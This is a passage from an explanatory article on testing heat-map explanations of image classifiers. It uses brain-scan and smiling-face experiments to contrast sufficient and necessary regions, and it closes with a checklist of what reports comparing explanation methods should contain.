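Their experiment with brain scans shows how different the two regions can be. They explained why a ResNet18 had classified 20 scans as showing bleeding. The sufficient regions marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every area. This resembles an OR rule, since one area of bleeding is enough for a positive result. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region could wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed the other areas.

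The four existing heat-map methods in the experiment often found sufficient regions but never small necessary ones. The comparison favours the new method, which optimised its regions for these two properties.

"Necessary" also has an unusual meaning here. In one scan, hiding every area of bleeding lowered the classifier's output only to about 0.64, its output for an average scan. The region counts as necessary because the output fell to that level. But if the classifier reports bleeding whenever its output is above 0.5, it would still report bleeding with the region hidden, so the region would fail Kelly and Chockler's test.

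In a second experiment, on 100 photographs of smiling celebrities, the filler had a large effect. Bharti and colleagues replaced the sufficient region, the mouth, with generated content that fitted the rest of the face. The generator produced another smile, so the prediction didn't change. The necessary region also included the dimples and eyes, and when the generator replaced all of these, about half of the new faces didn't smile. If a white rectangle had covered the mouth instead, the classifier might have stopped predicting a smile. A generator tests whether the rest of the face contains enough information to reconstruct the mouth, not whether the classifier needs the mouth to be visible.

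A region that passes both tests also doesn't show how its parts work together. The complete region contains both a spoon and a jar whether the classifier can recognise chocolate sauce from either object or needs both. Only the smaller regions distinguish these cases, because either object is sufficient in the first and either is necessary in the second. Researchers who publish a complete region should therefore also publish the sufficient and necessary regions.

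### What a report should contain

A reader needs the following information to interpret a comparison of explanation methods:

- **Both drops.** The report should give the covering drop and the highlighting drop before any combined score, along with the class flips. It should also give the classifier's output for a fully hidden picture. Without the figure of 0.64 for an average brain scan, a reader could easily misinterpret an output of 0.64 after covering.
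- **The area of the region.** This means its average share of the picture for each method, any limit on its size, and whether both tests used the same region.
- **The filler.** The report should also state the size and shape of the hidden patches. Blücher and colleagues measured how much each choice changed the area for a random order. The filler had the largest effect, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the patches' shape.
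- **A random control.** The control regions should have the same area and shape as the explanation's region and use the same filler. With the fillers that confused the classifier most, Blücher and colleagues found that a random order beat established methods on both tests.
- **The uncertainty.** The report should state the number of pictures and give a confidence interval for the difference between two methods. If both methods explained the same pictures, the interval should come from the differences within each picture, because some pictures are easier than others for every method.
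- **Results for each picture.** Averages don't show whether the same explanations passed both tests. Suppose method A passes both tests on 50 of 100 pictures and fails both on the other 50. Method B passes only covering on 50 pictures and only highlighting on the other 50. Both methods pass each test half the time, but method B never finds a region that passes both. Even a short report can show this by counting the pictures on which a method passed both tests, only covering, only highlighting, or neither.
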